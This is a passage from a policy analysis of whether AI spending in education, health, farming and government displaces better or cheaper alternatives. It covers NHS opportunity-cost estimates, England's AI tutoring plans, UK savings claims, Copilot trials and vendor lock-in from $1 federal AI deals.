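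It is harder to tell whether AI is the cheaper intervention when it replaces the part of a programme that made it effective. The Center for Global Development cites one-to-one tutoring as a proven solution that AI might make cheaper. But phone tutoring in Botswana seems to have worked mainly because an instructor talked with the child, and many pupils in Tennessee ignored their AI tutor. An AI tutor may explain fractions as well as a person does and still fail to keep a child working.

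Farming advice raises the same problem. The Center for Global Development puts AI-tailored advice in its second group because ordinary advice services have had inconsistent results. The Innovation Commission is more optimistic, citing a weather-based pest alert that raised yields by 7 percent for potato farmers in Bangladesh and a digital advice service that raised profits by $4.50 to $13 per farmer in Odisha. Both may be right, since a warning about a specific threat is much easier to act on than general advice.

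A proven programme can also be a reason to spend less on AI. In Precision Development's focus groups, farmers understood a percentage better when the message also gave it as a number out of 100. Rewording the message costs little and, if many farmers misread the forecast, could help as much as a more accurate model.

### The World Bank's case for moving quickly

The World Bank wants poorer countries to adopt AI soon. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a lifeline that developing economies "should seize" and says they need neither large models nor big data centres. The Bank advises these countries to adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to build advanced systems. Its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defines "small AI" as affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems, such as an app that identifies a crop pest from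 a photo.

This is sensible advice on what to buy, and it rules out many of the worst purchases, such as a national language model for a country whose schools have no power. But a small AI tool isn't necessarily effective. The same brief says lightweight AI tutors produce gains comparable to an extra year of schooling, but the average gain in the World Bank's own pooled results is smaller than what pupils in poorer countries usually learn in a year.

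"Small AI" can also need expensive infrastructure. The World Bank reports that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two thirds lack dependable internet. Worldwide, 2.2 billion people are offline. The cost of an AI tool should include the full cost of a school's internet connection if the tool is the only reason for it, but only part if the school needs the connection anyway, for payroll or exam registration.

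Moving quickly is easiest to justify when a programme is cheap and easy to stop. If India's forecasts earn farmers an average of 50 cents each, every season of delay costs them $19 million, while sending useless forecasts wastes $1 million. Going ahead is then worthwhile if the chance of success is better than about one in 19. This assumes that officials first check, as India's did, that the forecasts beat what farmers already know, because wrong forecasts could cost farmers far more than the programme's budget. The case for speed is weaker for a ministry that must buy tablets for every school, since it can't get that money back if pupils stop using the software.

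## Does AI spending displace other services, or free money for them?

A ministry that buys software for every school has less to spend on other things, unless the money is new or the software saves as much as it costs. Supporters of AI spending often claim one or the other. There is very little direct evidence on either claim, because researchers have rarely, if ever, tracked which services shrank to pay for AI. Most claims that AI saves money rest on forecasts or on staff estimates of their own time. The best measurements of displacement come from spending on new medicines.

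### Where displacement would show up

What AI can displace depends on who pays for it.

| Where the resources come from | What AI could displace | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed general budget | Any other service in that budget | Services shrink more in places that bought AI than in similar places that did not |
| A fund reserved for technology | Other technology, such as internet connections | Rejected bids to the fund, and what ministers cut to create it |
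| A donor's grant | The donor's other projects | The donor's total giving before and after |
| Staff time | Lessons, home visits, inspections | Records of how staff spend their hours |

A reserved fund can hide displacement. If a head teacher can spend a grant only on technology, buying AI with it takes no money from the school's tutoring. But ministers chose the size of the fund, and they might have spent the money on tutors instead. The head teacher and the minister can therefore honestly give different answers about what AI replaced.

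Donor funding for AI takes no money from other services if the donor would not have funded anything else, as when a technology company gives away its own chatbot. Staff still spend time on the chatbot.

### What extra money buys in the NHS

Claxton and colleagues used differences between places to estimate k, the displacement price in England's National Health Service (NHS), at £12,936 per QALY.

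At the time, 152 local bodies bought nearly all of England's health care. The researchers compared these bodies' spending with their death rates in different clinical areas. Sicker places tend to get more money, which can make spending look ineffective. To correct for this, the researchers used social and economic factors that predict a place's health spending but should affect deaths only through that spending. They had usable death data for 11 of 23 clinical areas. They converted deaths avoided into QALYs, with assumptions about how long the survivors would live and in what health, and extended the result to the other 12 areas.

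Claxton and colleagues estimated an 89 percent chance that k was below £20,000 and a 97 percent chance that it was below £30,000. Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, object that these percentages cover only the statistical uncertainty in the link between spending and deaths, not the assumptions needed to turn deaths into QALYs. An early version of Claxton and colleagues' research gave £18,317, which differed from the final estimate mainly because of how the team treated spending that its model had failed to assign to any clinical area. Zamora and Towse found several plausible sets of assumptions that would put k between £20,000 and £30,000.

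Later estimates by overlapping teams ranged from £5,000 to £15,000. k therefore seems likely to be below £20,000, but £12,936 is an imprecise estimate.

### Twenty years of new medicines

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new drugs the NHS must pay for. In *Population-health impact of new drugs*, Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024) estimated how its decisions between 2000 and 2020 affected the whole population's health. They found that 183 new drugs gave about 19.8 million patients an extra 3.75 million QALYs, at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. Using the British health department's figure of £15,000 per QALY for k, they calculated that the same money would have produced 5 million QALYs in existing services, so the new drugs caused a net loss of about 1.25 million.

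Dividing the drugs' cost by the gain gives an average of about £20,000 per QALY. Whether the result is positive or negative depends on whether k is above or below that figure.

| Assumed k | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| £12,936 | 5.8 million | Loss of 2.1 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | Loss of 1.25 million |
| £20,000 | 3.75 million | About zero |
| £30,000 | 2.5 million | Gain of 1.25 million |

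Based on the evidence about k, the drugs probably displaced more health than they produced. But under assumptions that Zamora and Towse find plausible, the drugs would have produced a net gain in health.

The total also combines gains from some drugs with losses from others. Drugs for infections typically cost about £6,500 per QALY and produced a net gain, while cancer drugs typically cost £30,000 per QALY and accounted for a net loss of 870,000 QALYs. One drug for advanced stomach cancer cost £43,206 per QALY, so for each year of healthy life it gave a patient, other patients lost 2.88 years.

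Nobody can identify those other patients. Naci told Euronews (2024) that the researchers estimated the total health lost without linking it to specific care. They predicted the loss from k rather than counting cancelled operations.

The NHS must fund a drug that NICE recommends, usually within three months, but no such rule makes a hospital buy a chatbot. Many AI tools are also far cheaper than patented drugs, and some may cost less than what they replace, in which case they take no money from other services. The size of the loss from these drugs therefore can't be applied to AI, but AI could likewise work, reach millions of people and still leave the population less healthy.

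Governments sometimes accept that loss on purpose. Since April 2026, NICE has used a limit of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for most drugs, up from £20,000 to £30,000, and it expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to trade pressure from the United States and lobbying by drug companies. It cites an estimate that spending another £1 billion a year on new medicines would lead to a loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs a year, which implies a k of about £8,300. At £13,000, which the editorial gives as the usual estimate, the loss would still be about 77,000 QALYs.

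### Looking for the service that lost money

If new drugs displace other care, local managers might be expected to know what they cut. For *Opportunity costs and local health service spending decisions* (2016), Karlsberg Schaffer, Sussex and colleagues interviewed ten senior managers from the seven health boards that run the NHS in Wales. The interviews covered October 2010 to March 2013, when health spending per person in Wales fell by 1 percent a year in cash terms, so displacement should have been easy to find.

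No board could link a displaced service to any particular NICE recommendation. Most had set aside a contingency fund, and six of the seven mentioned efficiency savings, meaning lower costs with no assumed loss of quality. One had asked the Welsh government for more money. Two boards described services they had displaced, but in response to general cost pressures.

A larger Dutch study had a similar result. In *Case-studies of displacement effects in Dutch hospital care*, Wammes, Frederix and colleagues (2020) interviewed 84 people about six expensive technologies, including surgical robots and implanted heart pumps, and did not observe any direct displacement of high-value care. Staff described cost-cutting as a permanent process, separate from the arrival of new equipment.

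These interviews are good evidence of how managers make decisions but weaker evidence of what patients lost, because a manager's account of cancelled services would not include the small delays and diluted care that Lomas and colleagues describe. Paying for a new drug with efficiency savings has an opportunity cost even if it displaces no existing service. If a health board saves £1 million by buying cheaper supplies and spends it on the drug, it cannot spend that money on more nurses.

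The interviews weaken the Lancet calculation's assumption that the NHS budget is fixed. When a government covers an overspend, the cost falls on other public services or on taxpayers, so k for the health service no longer measures the loss.

The most useful Dutch finding for AI is about which departments bear the cost of a new technology. Hospitals there pay for expensive drugs from a separate budget, and pressure on that budget spreads across all departments. Pressure from other technologies mostly stays within the department that adopted them. An AI system paid for centrally could therefore slightly reduce the money available to every department, including those that never use it, while one paid for by a radiology department would mostly reduce the money for other radiology services. A search for displacement would need to cover the whole hospital in the first case but could focus on radiology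 in the second.

### England's tutors and its AI tutors

Tutoring in England looks like a recent case of displacement. After schools closed in the pandemic, the government subsidised human tutoring through the National Tutoring Programme, which cost roughly £1 billion over four school years. That funding ended in 2024, and in January 2026 the Department for Education announced AI tutoring tools that could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year.

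The £23 million mentioned in the announcement *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* is for a separate programme, EdTech Testbeds, in which more than 1,000 schools and colleges try out AI and assistive technology. The AI tutoring contracts are worth £2.4 million at most, since a later press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, offers £300,000 each to up to eight companies. Even £23 million is about 2 percent of what the human tutoring programme cost, so AI spending on this scale cannot explain why that programme ended.

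The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that AI tutors simply replaced the tutoring programme. A Conservative government created the programme as a temporary response to the pandemic and funded it only until the summer of 2024. Labour ministers took office that July, did not renew it, and announced the AI tools 18 months later. *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools* (Downes, 2026) summarises work by the education researcher Ben Williamson that traces the AI tutoring policy through the three years before the announcement, so the policy began to take shape while the human programme was still running.

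Ministers justify the AI tools mainly by pointing to unequal access to tutoring. Richer families are far more likely to pay for tutors, and only about a quarter of disadvantaged pupils get a grade 5 or better in both English and maths at 16, compared with just over half of other pupils. Ministers also say the tools will complement face-to-face teaching, not replace it.

They also cite evidence that one-to-one tutoring speeds up learning by about five months. The figure comes from the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools. Chantler-Hicks (2026), in *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, points out that the studies covered tuition by a teacher, a teaching assistant or another adult, not by AI, and that 30-minute sessions three to five times a week for up to ten weeks worked best. The foundation's chief executive, Becky Francis, called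 the evidence on AI tutoring "in its infancy". The Tutor Trust's *DfE announce new AI tuition tools* reports a smaller gain from its own human tutors, three months of extra progress in a randomised trial. Gains in trials may not carry over to a national rollout, and AI tutoring has so far produced much smaller gains in ordinary American schools than in short pilots.

The government compares AI tutoring with no tutoring. That is now a fair description of what many poor pupils would otherwise get, partly because the government decided not to renew the programme. If the comparison were with human tutoring, AI would look worse on learning and better on cost. If tools developed for £2.4 million did reach 450,000 pupils, development would cost about £5 per pupil, excluding running costs. The estimate of 450,000 is also generous, because in January it covered pupils in years 9 to 11, and it was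 the same in April, when the tools were for years 9 and 10 only.

The trial is still at an early stage. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reported the choice of suppliers in June. Teachers are due to help design the tools and supervise tests in schools during 2026, and successful tools are due to become available nationally in 2027. Suppliers will report on the impact of their own tools, which is a weak form of evaluation. In September, a separate government-funded pilot found that most companies' claims about educational technology were "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*).

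Better evidence is coming, though it may arrive late. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launces three landmark studies* describes three randomised trials of AI use by pupils, planned for spring and summer 2027. The trials will compare guided AI with ordinary homework support, revision without AI, or standard chatbots. None compares AI with a human tutor.

AI tools could still displace human tutors inside schools. Schools can pay for tutors out of the extra money they get for disadvantaged pupils, and a head teacher with a free AI tool may stop doing so. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reports that tutors want the government to consult them before it introduces the tools, partly because they fear the tools will lack human oversight. The department could test for displacement cheaply by counting the hours of human tutoring in the pilot schools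 and in similar schools without the tools. A fall only in the pilot schools would be much better evidence of displacement than the order of two announcements.

### AI grants during aid cuts

Foreign aid raises the same problem. In 2025 the United States closed USAID, its main aid agency, and Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. Donors have continued to fund AI projects in clinics and schools. This does not show that AI is taking the place of nurses and medicines, because Britain cut its aid to pay for defence, and a foundation that funds an AI trial may never have paid for the clinics that lost their money.

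A stronger case for displacement would need a donor whose total budget fell while its AI budget did not. If a donor cut its health budget from $100 million to $60 million but kept $10 million for AI, funding for its other health projects would fall from $90 million to $50 million. A proportionate cut would have left $6 million for AI and $54 million for the other projects. Protecting AI would therefore have cost the other projects at most $4 million, and only if the donor was free to move the money.

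Aid cuts matter even when AI did not cause them, because they probably lower k. Claxton and colleagues found that changes in spending affected health more where local NHS bodies were under greater financial pressure. A country that has just lost funding for vaccines can probably buy more health with its next dollar than it could before. The same AI project could therefore go from good value to bad value, as the treatment in Rao and colleagues' example does when k falls from $500 to $200.

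Budget pressure also makes AI more attractive when it cuts the cost of a service that is still funded. In Kenyan drug shops, for example, software that checks malaria tests helps direct a smaller subsidy to people who are infected.

### The £45 billion estimate

The British government argues that AI will free money. Its *State of Digital Government* review estimated potential benefits of £45 billion a year. According to *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), such estimates informed the 2025 Spending Review's commitment to "a step change in investment" in digital technology and AI. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI.

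The £45 billion estimate covers all kinds of digitisation, such as moving paper forms online, not just AI. The government did not cite a source for it. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* gives a second-hand breakdown: £36 billion from more productive staff, £6 billion from less fraud and £4 billion from changes to services. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. Nearly four fifths of the estimate depends on the value of staff time.

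A rival estimate by the Tony Blair Institute and the AI company Faculty shows how such numbers can get so large. It seems to start with the £176 billion that Britain spends on public employees and assume that AI can automate about a third of their tasks, which gives £58 billion. Subtracting the cost of developing the systems leaves £40 billion a year. The calculation treats a third of the tasks as a third of the pay, but few employees have work that divides so neatly that their employer could stop paying for a third of it.

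Estimates based on specific tasks are much smaller. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted about 143 million complex, repetitive government transactions a year and judged 84 percent of them highly automatable. Saving one minute on each of those would free about 1,200 years of work, which Connected by Data values at about £29 million, using a salary of £24,000. Even saving ten minutes on each would be worth less than 1 percent of the £36 billion. The Turing figure covers only some of central government's work, so it can't disprove the larger estimate, but nearly all of the £36 billion would have to come from elsewhere.

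Reducing fraud is a more promising source of cash, because money recovered or never paid out shows up directly in the budget. Britain overpaid about £9.7 billion in benefits in 2023–24, and unpaid tax came to £39.8 billion, so a £6 billion saving is at least conceivable. The main danger is false accusations. Governments in Australia and the Netherlands wrongly pursued large numbers of families using automated systems, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal.

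### The minutes that staff report saving

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial in which 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for writing and summarising documents, between September and December 2024. The most publicised result was an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that such tools help the government "make better use of taxpayers' money", according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*.

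The 26 minutes is users' own estimate of the time they saved, not a timed measurement. Microsoft acknowledges that the results "reflect self-reported experiences". People are poor judges of how long their own tasks take, and Parker notes that some studies don't let participants answer that a task took longer with AI.

The Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot separately over the same months, with about 1,000 licences. Its staff reported saving time on written work, but the department found no robust evidence that this had made them more productive. It had collected little data on productivity, so the result doesn't show that the tool failed. In another government trial, software developers estimated that AI coding assistants saved them 56 minutes a day. This figure is also self-reported, but the real saving could be larger today because coding is one of the tasks at which AI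 has improved fastest.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a trial that used a better method, randomising 464 teachers in 108 English schools. One group was encouraged to use Aila, an AI lesson planner, and the other was told not to. The Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on planning, 49 minutes less than the other group's three hours and 19 minutes. Teachers recorded their work in diaries, which can also be wrong, but a habit of misjudging time should affect both groups about equally.

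Because the comparison teachers could use other AI tools, the trial may understate how much time AI in general saves. But use of Aila declined over the ten weeks, so multiplying 49 minutes by the number of weeks in a school year would probably overstate the long-term saving. The trial was too short to show which bias is larger. It does establish that AI can save skilled public employees some time, and the next step is to find out what happens to that time.

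### When saved time becomes money

A *cash-releasing saving* frees money that a public body can spend on something else. Saving staff time doesn't free money by itself, because the employees' salaries stay the same.

Suppose a department of 1,000 people really does save 26 minutes per person per day. Over 220 working days that comes to about 95,000 hours, or nearly 60 full-time jobs. If each job costs £45,000 a year, the time is worth about £2.6 million. At an invented licence fee of £200 per person, the software costs £200,000. The department can spend the £2.6 million elsewhere only if it employs nearly 60 fewer people than it otherwise would. If it keeps everyone, it has £200,000 less to spend on other things, and any gain has to come from better or faster work.

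The department would cover the fees by leaving just five posts unfilled, so a cheap tool can pay for itself even if most of the reported time savings never reduce spending. A system with high integration and training costs would need to turn much more of the saved time into lower spending to break even.

In the formula for net benefit, a cash-releasing saving reduces the extra cost, ΔC, while time used to provide a better service increases the extra benefit, ΔE. The same hour can't do both, so a business case that includes both the salary saved and the extra patients seen in that hour counts the hour twice.

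Connected by Data argues that time savings become cash mainly where the amount of work is steady and AI lets fewer people do all of it, as with answering routine calls or entering data from forms. Where there is a queue, public bodies will usually use the time to shorten it. That may be very valuable, but it saves money only when waiting costs the state money, as when an elderly person stays in a hospital bed because their social care hasn't been arranged.

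Technology has helped to cut administrative staff before. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shed more than 36,000 of its most junior officials between 2010 and 2024, a fall of 63 percent, and the tax authority shed more than 23,000. Connected by Data suspects that the easiest savings of this kind have therefore already been made. But those cuts happened during years of tight budgets, so they don't show how many jobs technology alone would have removed.

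Time that looks wasted may already have a use. Connected by Data heard that when a government AI team asked family doctors whether they wanted software to reduce missed appointments, the doctors said no, because they used the gaps to catch up on paperwork and late-running visits. Parker describes a similar risk in social work, where AI transcription seemed to give staff more time for families, but some managers implied that they might use the time to increase caseloads. The service would then handle more cases, but perhaps with more stress and more resignations.

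The Treasury's rules may push money towards AI. According to Connected by Data, investment cases in the 2025 Spending Review had to show a cash return within three years. Programmes that support young children can repay their cost over decades through higher earnings and less crime, but can hardly do so in three years. An AI system can meet the rule on paper with an optimistic forecast of staff savings. AI could therefore displace a preventive programme without anyone comparing the two.

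Many estimates of savings also don't properly account for opportunity cost or lifetime cost (all costs until a system is retired), according to Ada Lovelace Institute findings reported in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026). The institute also found that AI companies influence much of the research and that few studies follow a pilot after it ends. It is not opposed to the technology, and its own small study of social workers found some promising gains in speed and quality.

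New Zealand has gone further than Britain in treating AI as a source of cash. Its government plans to cut 8,700 public service jobs, about 14 percent of the total, by 2029 and save NZ$2.4 billion, and the finance minister has said that computers will do some of the work. In *Deploying AI could cost more than employing people*, an opinion article from May 2026, the law professor Andhov objects that the government has not published what the AI will cost to run. The salaries saved will certainly be cash-releasing, but AI may not be what freed the money, because a government can cut jobs without any software. If the systems can do the work, the saving is the salaries minus the cost of the AI, but if they can't, New Zealanders will lose the service and still have paid for the AI.

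## Why do governments and donors buy AI before making the comparison?

New Zealand's government announced how much AI would save on salaries before it published what the AI would cost to run. Some buyers don't compare AI with the alternatives first because they lack the means to do so. For its 2026 report, the World Bank asked governments how they evaluate their AI investments. Of the 24 low- and lower-middle-income economies in the sample, 80 percent had no method or only basic ones, such as counting users. A count of users can't show whether an AI tutor taught pupils more than a coach would have.

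A lack of skill is only part of the explanation. Britain has plenty of analysts, yet it planned extra digital and AI spending around savings estimates that included one with no published source. The people who approve, advise on and sell AI projects often gain more from a purchase than from a comparison.

### What a minister can announce

The World Bank judges that national language models and new computing centres bring governments political visibility more readily than building capable teams or improving data. This is plausible, though the World Bank's claim is not a measurement. A national model has a name and a launch date, while the public sees teacher coaching as a few hundred extra salaries, and the better test scores may arrive under the next minister. In January 2026, English ministers announced that AI tutoring tools might help up to 450,000 pupils, months before the government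 had chosen the companies to develop them.

Technology isn't the only way to get attention. Tamil Nadu's 200,000 volunteer tutors were at least as visible as an app, and the programme was good value. A showy start can also end well. Singapore set out to train its own language models for South-East Asia, then switched to customising existing ones as better open models appeared. The World Bank cites this as evidence that a modest early investment can leave a government free to change course.

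### Who teaches the officials

Officials' spending on technology also depends on what trainers tell them. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, assigned elite officials in Pakistan to AI workshops by lottery. The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and influenced their decisions, including how much they allocated to digitisation. Training in "AI fairness activism" reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and the funding they allocated.

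These officials, whom the researchers call deputy ministers, are career civil servants who win their posts through a competitive exam. *Training Policymakers in AI* (2021), the plan Chen, Mehmood and Naseer registered before the trial, divided 300 of them into three equal groups. One would learn about the benefits of AI for policy, one about its dangers, and one would get no training. The groups faced the same technology and public needs, so any difference in spending came from the message.

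The extra spending may still be justified. On an online platform where citizens rate civil servants, AI training improved officials' ratings, particularly for land disputes, while fairness training lowered them. But the ratings measure how people feel about an official's effort, not what else the money might have bought.

Persuasion also spreads through an organisation. The World Bank reports that the Pakistani officials' subordinates became more supportive of AI without being trained themselves. In an experiment among the Bank's own employees, Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma (*How Do Organizations Learn?*) found that research on generative AI spread further when they shared it with senior staff. A company that wants to sell to a ministry therefore has good reason to start with its senior officials. Alibaba Cloud, which sells AI services, is helping to run a national AI leadership programme for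 senior Pakistani officials (MEA Tech Watch, *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector*, 2026). Such a course may be good, but a supplier has little reason to teach officials when a cheaper option without AI would be enough.

Officials also hear that they must hurry. *The future is not paperwork*, in the Pakistani newspaper The News, tells readers that serious nations "are not debating whether" to use AI. Google's policy agenda for Pakistan calls for widespread adoption of AI, with help for governments. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US government, presented a 2025 deal for Anthropic's AI model Claude as a way to cement American leadership in AI (GSA 2025). These arguments would apply equally to a good AI system and a bad one.

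Apolitical (2025), which runs AI training for public servants, makes a better argument for haste. It says that public servants are already adopting AI from the bottom up and that governments "need to move fast to keep pace". This is a good reason to write rules and train staff quickly, but a much weaker reason to buy a system for every school.

Training can also make officials better at comparing. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes another Pakistani trial, in which one group of officials learned to tell cause from coincidence through a textbook, lectures and essays, while another group studied a self-help book. The officials then chose between deworming children and building computer labs in schools, a decision Pakistan faced at the time. After reading a summary of a randomised trial of deworming, the share of trained officials who chose it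 rose from 40 to 80 percent. Officials without the training did not respond in this way.

Officials made this choice in an experiment, and they might act differently in a real budget decision under political pressure. Still, the result suggests that publishing more evidence won't change many purchases unless officials have learned to use it.

### A year of AI for a dollar

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) announced a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA) to give each federal agency ChatGPT for a year for $1. Anthropic and Google made similar offers. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders and about 3.4 million people had access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

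A dollar can't cover the cost of serving a whole agency, so the supplier must expect to gain something later. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law quoted by FedScoop, thinks the gain is *lock-in*, which makes it hard for the buyer to change supplier. This can happen without any technical obstacle, because staff build up projects and habits around one chatbot and "most people just stay with whatever it is". US purchasing rules already warn officials about suppliers that price below cost to win business.

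| Product | Introductory price | Terms by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage-based prices for 27 months from October |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off usage-based prices |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency for a year | Introductory price extended to 28 February 2027 |

Even the government's own AI platform is no longer free for agencies, according to Will's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026).

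Tillipman predicted that agencies would lose their bargaining power when their contracts came up for renewal. The new terms only partly support this. Agencies went from paying almost nothing to paying for everything they use, but OpenAI and Anthropic both offer large discounts and require no minimum purchase, so an agency can stop buying at any time. However, the value of the discounts depends on the list prices, which the suppliers set.

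Usage-based pricing also makes budgeting harder. Suppliers charge by the token, a chunk of text that the model reads or writes. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites market analysts who warn that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. Suppose an agency with 10,000 staff paid $1 for AI last year. This year, 9,500 of them use $2 worth a month and 500 use $100 worth. The agency pays $828,000 for the year, 72 percent of it for the 500 heavy users. If another 500 people become heavy users, the annual bill rises to about $1.4 million.

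Google's offer bundles its chatbot with 20 percent off the list price of Google's cloud services and builds on an earlier 71 percent discount on its office software, according to Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). An agency that wants to know whether the chatbot is worth having must separate its value from the value of these discounts.

GSA has a reasonable defence. Laura Stanton, then the acting head of its purchasing arm, said in the September announcement of OpenAI's renewal (GSA 2026) that agencies wanted to try AI before committing to a lengthy purchase. A cheap trial makes sense, but only if the buyer measures what happens without the tool and decides in advance what result would make it stop. Otherwise the trial year mostly gets people used to the product. GSA also credits the AI deals with $1.4 billion in savings, or about $400 for each employee with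 access. If that is the gap between the list price and the price paid, agencies would never have spent much of that money.

### How a free pilot can settle the tender

A government should compare its options when it issues a tender, which invites companies to compete for a contract. The World Bank warns that the decision may already have been made by then. During a cheap pilot or a donor-funded package, the system collects records of its conversations, staff adjust its settings, and engineers connect it to other databases. As this work accumulates, the system becomes harder to replace. None of it goes through normal purchasing, so the supplier is "chosen in all but name" before anyone signs a formal contract.

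Suppose an education ministry pilots an AI tutor for free in 200 schools and then holds a tender. A rival offers an equally good tutor for $400,000 a year, but switching would cost another $150,000 for retraining teachers and moving records. The first supplier can therefore charge up to $550,000 for the first year without costing the ministry more than the rival would, and use the extra income to recover the cost of the pilot.

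This tender doesn't include coaching for teachers because the ministry asked for bids to supply an AI tutor. The pilot had changed the question from "how should we improve maths?" to "which tutor should we buy?" Lock-in to one company makes the tutor more expensive, but it didn't cause that change.

### Paying for the launch and not the upkeep

Governments often fund software as if it were a building. The World Bank calls this the project model and contrasts it with a product model, in which someone keeps working on the system for as long as people use it.

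| | Project funding | Product funding |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A large sum for the launch, little afterwards | A steady budget every year |
| People | A big team of contractors who leave after handover | A small permanent team inside government |
| Contracts | One large one | Smaller ones that can move to another supplier |
| Users | Consulted at the end, if at all | Give feedback throughout |
| Typical course | Decay, then a more expensive rebuild | Continual small changes |

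The project model suits AI particularly badly because most of the cost of AI comes after launch. An AI system becomes less accurate as the rules and the people it deals with change, but it can go on approving or rejecting cases. When the decline becomes obvious, the government pays to modernise the system, by which time the supplier has often left with the knowledge of how the old one worked.

In a hypothetical example, an AI project might cost $1 million to build, $50,000 a year to maintain for three years, $1.5 million to rebuild in year five and $50,000 a year after that, for a total of $2.8 million over eight years. An official who compared only the launch price with the cost of coaching would have counted little more than a third of that total. A permanent team at $300,000 a year would cost $2.4 million over the same period and keep the system working throughout.

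The World Bank reports a claim from experienced practitioners that most government technology could provide 85 percent of the required functions for 10 percent of the usual cost if governments started small. This is a rule of thumb, too rough to use in a budget. The Bank has firmer evidence on overruns, citing studies in which one in six large technology projects exceeded its budget by about 200 percent. Even if the other five finished on budget, the average project would cost about a third more than planned.

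Budget rules can also directly favour AI over coaching. A donor or a technology fund may pay for a launch but not for salaries, and nearly all the cost of coaching is salaries. The ministry can then get money for the AI tutor in a year when it can't get any for coaches, even if both would cost the same over eight years.

### Nobody earns a commission on the cheap option

An AI company that charges $20 a year per pupil for a million pupils earns $20 million a year, so it can afford to spend $1 million on free pilots, conferences and visits to the ministry. Telling a million families what educated people earn would cost $180,000, at the 18 cents per child that it cost in Madagascar. No company could make much profit from that, so companies have little reason to promote it. They also have little to sell in lesson plans, which are easy to copy, or in coaching for teachers, which the ministry's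 own employees usually provide.

*What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* (Lorvo, 2026) describes policymakers as "inundated with proposals" for AI tools, with little guidance on which of them help. The World Bank reports that the number of firms lobbying on AI in the United States has risen rapidly since 2018.

Cheap programmes do have advocates. Pratham promotes targeted instruction, researchers promote whatever did well in their trials, and manufacturers promote bed nets. Lists of recommended programmes also work as a kind of advertising. Fairless, who writes on development policy, reports that British and World Bank project documents have mentioned structured pedagogy and Teaching at the Right Level much more often since the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel began recommending them. There is little rigorous evidence that the panel caused the change, but if it did,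 a committee and a good pamphlet had the effect of a large sales team.

### Earlier waves of enthusiasm

A *hype cycle* is a period in which people promise too much for a new technology, funders spend heavily on it, and the results arrive late, smaller than expected or not at all. Fairless sees several in development work. As mobile phones spread in the 2010s, charities rushed to test health services by phone. Uganda's government imposed its 2012 moratorium because it had received so many requests to join overlapping pilots, run on systems that could not exchange data. Most of the pilots never became national services.

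Aid agencies next tried blockchain for refugee payments, identity documents and land registries. A blockchain is a digital ledger shared across many computers so that no single organisation controls it. Some critics dismissed one cash-transfer pilot in Jordan as a "glorified spreadsheet", which suggests that the blockchain label itself was attracting money. Fairless cites a 2018 review of 43 uses of blockchain in development that found no documented evidence of the results their backers claimed.

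Some evidence suggests that AI is following the same path. In a survey of community health worker programmes run by charities, about 60 percent used an AI tool, but only one of 28 programmes reported meaningful integration with the public health system. Two thirds of the charities considered the systems they worked in unready for AI. In a later update covering 44 programmes, only a few were undergoing rigorous evaluation. Dean Karlan, former chief economist at USAID, says in *AI tools that actually do something* (Davison 2026) that there is more hype and excitement than evidence.

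The samples are small, and new technologies always start with more pilots than results. AI already has much better evidence than blockchain ever did, including randomised trials in which AI tutors raised test scores, and monsoon forecasts that improved on what farmers knew. Mobile health is probably the better comparison, because phones proved useful and the main waste was uncoordinated pilots. A hype cycle is also much easier to recognise after the technology has disappointed people than while it might still succeed.

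### What enthusiasm pays for

M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment service, began with £1 million each from Britain's aid department and Vodafone. Officials could not have ranked it against proven programmes beforehand, because no similar service had a track record. If donors had insisted on a full comparison first, Kenyans might have waited years for a service that later spread to other countries.

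Enthusiasm for AI can also bring in money that would not otherwise exist. Some of this support can't be moved to other uses, since a health ministry can't hire nurses with computing credits. Fairless notes that new programmes offer both funding and computing credits specifically for AI uses such as weather forecasting.

Delay has a price too, as with India's monsoon forecasts, so it's sometimes right to buy before making a full comparison.

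But M-Pesa's backers risked only £2 million, and the forecasts were cheap too. These examples don't justify signing an expensive national contract based on a pilot. They are also a weak reason to skip the comparison when good evidence about the alternatives already exists, as it does for primary school reading.

### Contracts that change the incentives

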